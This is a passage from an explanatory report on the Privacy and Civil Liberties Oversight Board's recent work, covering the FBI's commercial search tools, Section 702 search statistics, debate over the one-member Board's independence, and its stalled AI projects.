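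A few facts about them did reach the public. FBI employees search Babel Street themselves, while ZeroFox runs searches for the bureau. Because of the greater risk to privacy, FBI employees normally need an open assessment or investigation before they can use any of the three, although they can sometimes use Babel Street earlier. The staff presented this requirement as a safeguard. It creates a file that a supervisor will later review, but it is a fairly weak safeguard because an employee needs so little to open an assessment.

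The fullest public account of how the tools are used is an invented example in the appendix. The FBI receives a tip that someone has been talking online about attacking a school in a certain city. Analysts choose threat terms such as "kill" and "pipe bomb", FBI lawyers check the terms, and the software finds posts that combine them with the city's name. Analysts then discard false alarms and send the rest to a field office. The example appears under the heading "How the FBI has successfully used" the tools, but according to the appendix, none of its examples comes from a real case.

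The public version contains no figures on how many people the FBI searches for, how often the tools are wrong, or what happens to people they flag by mistake. Members of Congress may have learned some of this from the longer version.

Auditing is another weak point. Supervisors review investigation files every 90 days and the simplest assessments every 30 days, but the FBI does not check every search. It told staff that doing so would require vendors to store its searches permanently, which would endanger privacy. This concern has some merit, because a company's list of everyone the FBI has looked up would be very sensitive, but the bureau could perhaps keep such a log on its own systems.

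News coverage focused on location data. Staff confirmed that the FBI does not buy continuous or "real-time" location data from phone, internet or electronic service providers. The Record pointed out that this does not rule out buying other location data, and reported that the bureau uses Babel Street, which sells records of where people have been.

Others saw the report as one about AI. Swift and Dinzeo (2025), in *AI tools central to FBI counterterrorism efforts, US privacy board says*, described Clearview AI and similar products as key tools for the FBI, and reported that digital rights groups had serious concerns about the bureau's access to data brokers. The report's public text supports the point about data brokers better than the one about AI tools. It confirms that the FBI uses Clearview AI, but the details are withheld, so nobody outside government can tell from the text how often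 or how well. It otherwise mentions AI mainly as a reason intelligence agencies needed clearer rules and as a feature of a legal research service.

Staff made no formal recommendations. They explained that several of the FBI's policies were too new to judge, and that the 2017 vote had limited the project to the FBI, so they could not address other agencies' purchases from data brokers. Both reasons are fair, but the eight-year review ends by advising the FBI to keep evaluating new tools, which gives Congress little to act on.

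PCLOB's *Oversight Reports* page includes a classified report. Agencies and congressional committees received the full report, but the public can read only a summary.

### Section 702 and domestic terrorism

The Section 702 report came out on 2 April 2026, less than three weeks before the law was due to expire. The Board had opened the project in December 2024, shortly before it lost its quorum, so staff could still finish it. Staff looked only at what had changed since the Board's 2023 report. They concluded that the programme was still one of the country's most valuable sources of foreign intelligence and that Congress's 2024 reforms seemed to be working.

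The FBI searched the data for Americans 57,094 times in 2023 and 7,413 times in 2025, a fall of about 87%. In the first months after the reforms, 98.5% of these searches followed the rules. Each search is now reviewed beforehand and audited twice afterwards, a far stricter process than the FBI uses for commercial tools.

Two other figures are less reassuring. Nextgov noted that there were 5,518 searches in 2024, so the number rose by about a third the following year. Searches on politically sensitive subjects, such as prominent politicians, journalists or religious groups, rose from 227 to 839.

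PCLOB's staff also worried that the FBI might now be searching too little. Officials had told them that paperwork, constant audits and fear of punishment for mistakes might deter employees from making justified searches, which could cause the bureau to miss threats. The staff suggested that the government might also not be using the data enough to vet foreigners who apply to travel to the United States.

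In autumn 2026 staff published a report on the FBI's priorities in domestic terrorism. The subject belongs to the half of the domestic terrorism project that concerns particular groups. Williams had been keenest to finish the other half, on online speech.

### Is a one-member Board independent?

Critics had objected to the arrangement from the start, and the Section 702 report intensified the dispute. Kia Hamadanchy of the American Civil Liberties Union told Nextgov that the Board no longer had the independence or the multiple members it was meant to have. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the document "a BethCLOB report". Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Trump had illegally fired the other members and that Williams was now calling for more warrantless spying.

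A spokesperson replied that the Board "continues to produce professional staff reports" under rules it adopted when it had a quorum. Williams had made a similar case in her 2025 speech, noting that the Board had kept working during earlier periods without a quorum and that staff had produced recommendations on CIA activities during the most recent one. When Laperruque asked her there whether a President who could fire members for any reason would undermine the Board, she declined to comment on the dismissals and said the statute gave members no explicit protection.

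The agency is right about the procedure. The policy dates from before the removals, and staff had worked on most of these subjects for years under members of both parties. The airport report is also good evidence that staff could still make recommendations an agency would dislike.

But the Board previously lost its quorum through resignations and expired terms. Williams has seen the President remove her colleagues and can expect no better protection herself, and no report can be published without her approval. Readers have also lost the separate statements in which members explained their disagreements. In 2023 they could compare the majority's case for court approval of searches with the Republicans' case against it. The 2026 report gives only one view, so readers cannot know what Felten or LeBlanc would have disputed.

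### AI and the missing plan

Neither the AI working group that the Board listed in March 2022 nor the workstream on emerging technologies has led to a public report. Staff have dealt with AI only where it came up in projects on other subjects, as it did with face matching at airports and the FBI's search tools.

The agency is not using AI for its own work either. According to PCLOB's *Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), as of September 2025 it had no "covered AI" (AI subject to the White House's rules for federal agencies) and did not expect to use any. It will reconsider once it has a quorum. The AI-assisted audits that the members wanted to research in 2022 are therefore on hold at best.

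The 2022–2026 strategic plan expired at the end of the fiscal year, on 30 September 2026. PCLOB has listed no successor and cannot send one to Congress without a quorum. The plan was only partly in force before it expired, because the notice on PCLOB's website cancels anything that conflicts with Trump's executive orders.

The agency may soon be unable to publish even staff reports. Williams's term ended in January 2026, and the statute allows a member to stay for up to a year afterwards. Unless the Senate confirms her for another term, she will have to leave by late January 2027. If nobody has joined by then, staff will have no one to approve their work.

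| Project listed in March 2022 | Public result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| FBI searches of Section 702 data | Covered in the Board's 2023 report and the staff report of April 2026 |
| Facial recognition in aviation security | Staff report on TSA checkpoints, May 2025 |
| Domestic terrorism | Staff report on the FBI's priorities, autumn 2026 |
| FBI use of open-source information | Staff report, November 2025, with details of the three most sensitive tools withheld |
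| Working group on AI and machine learning | Public forum in July 2024; no report |
| Workstream on emerging technologies | No report |
| Process for disclosing software flaws | No report; no longer on the list of current projects |
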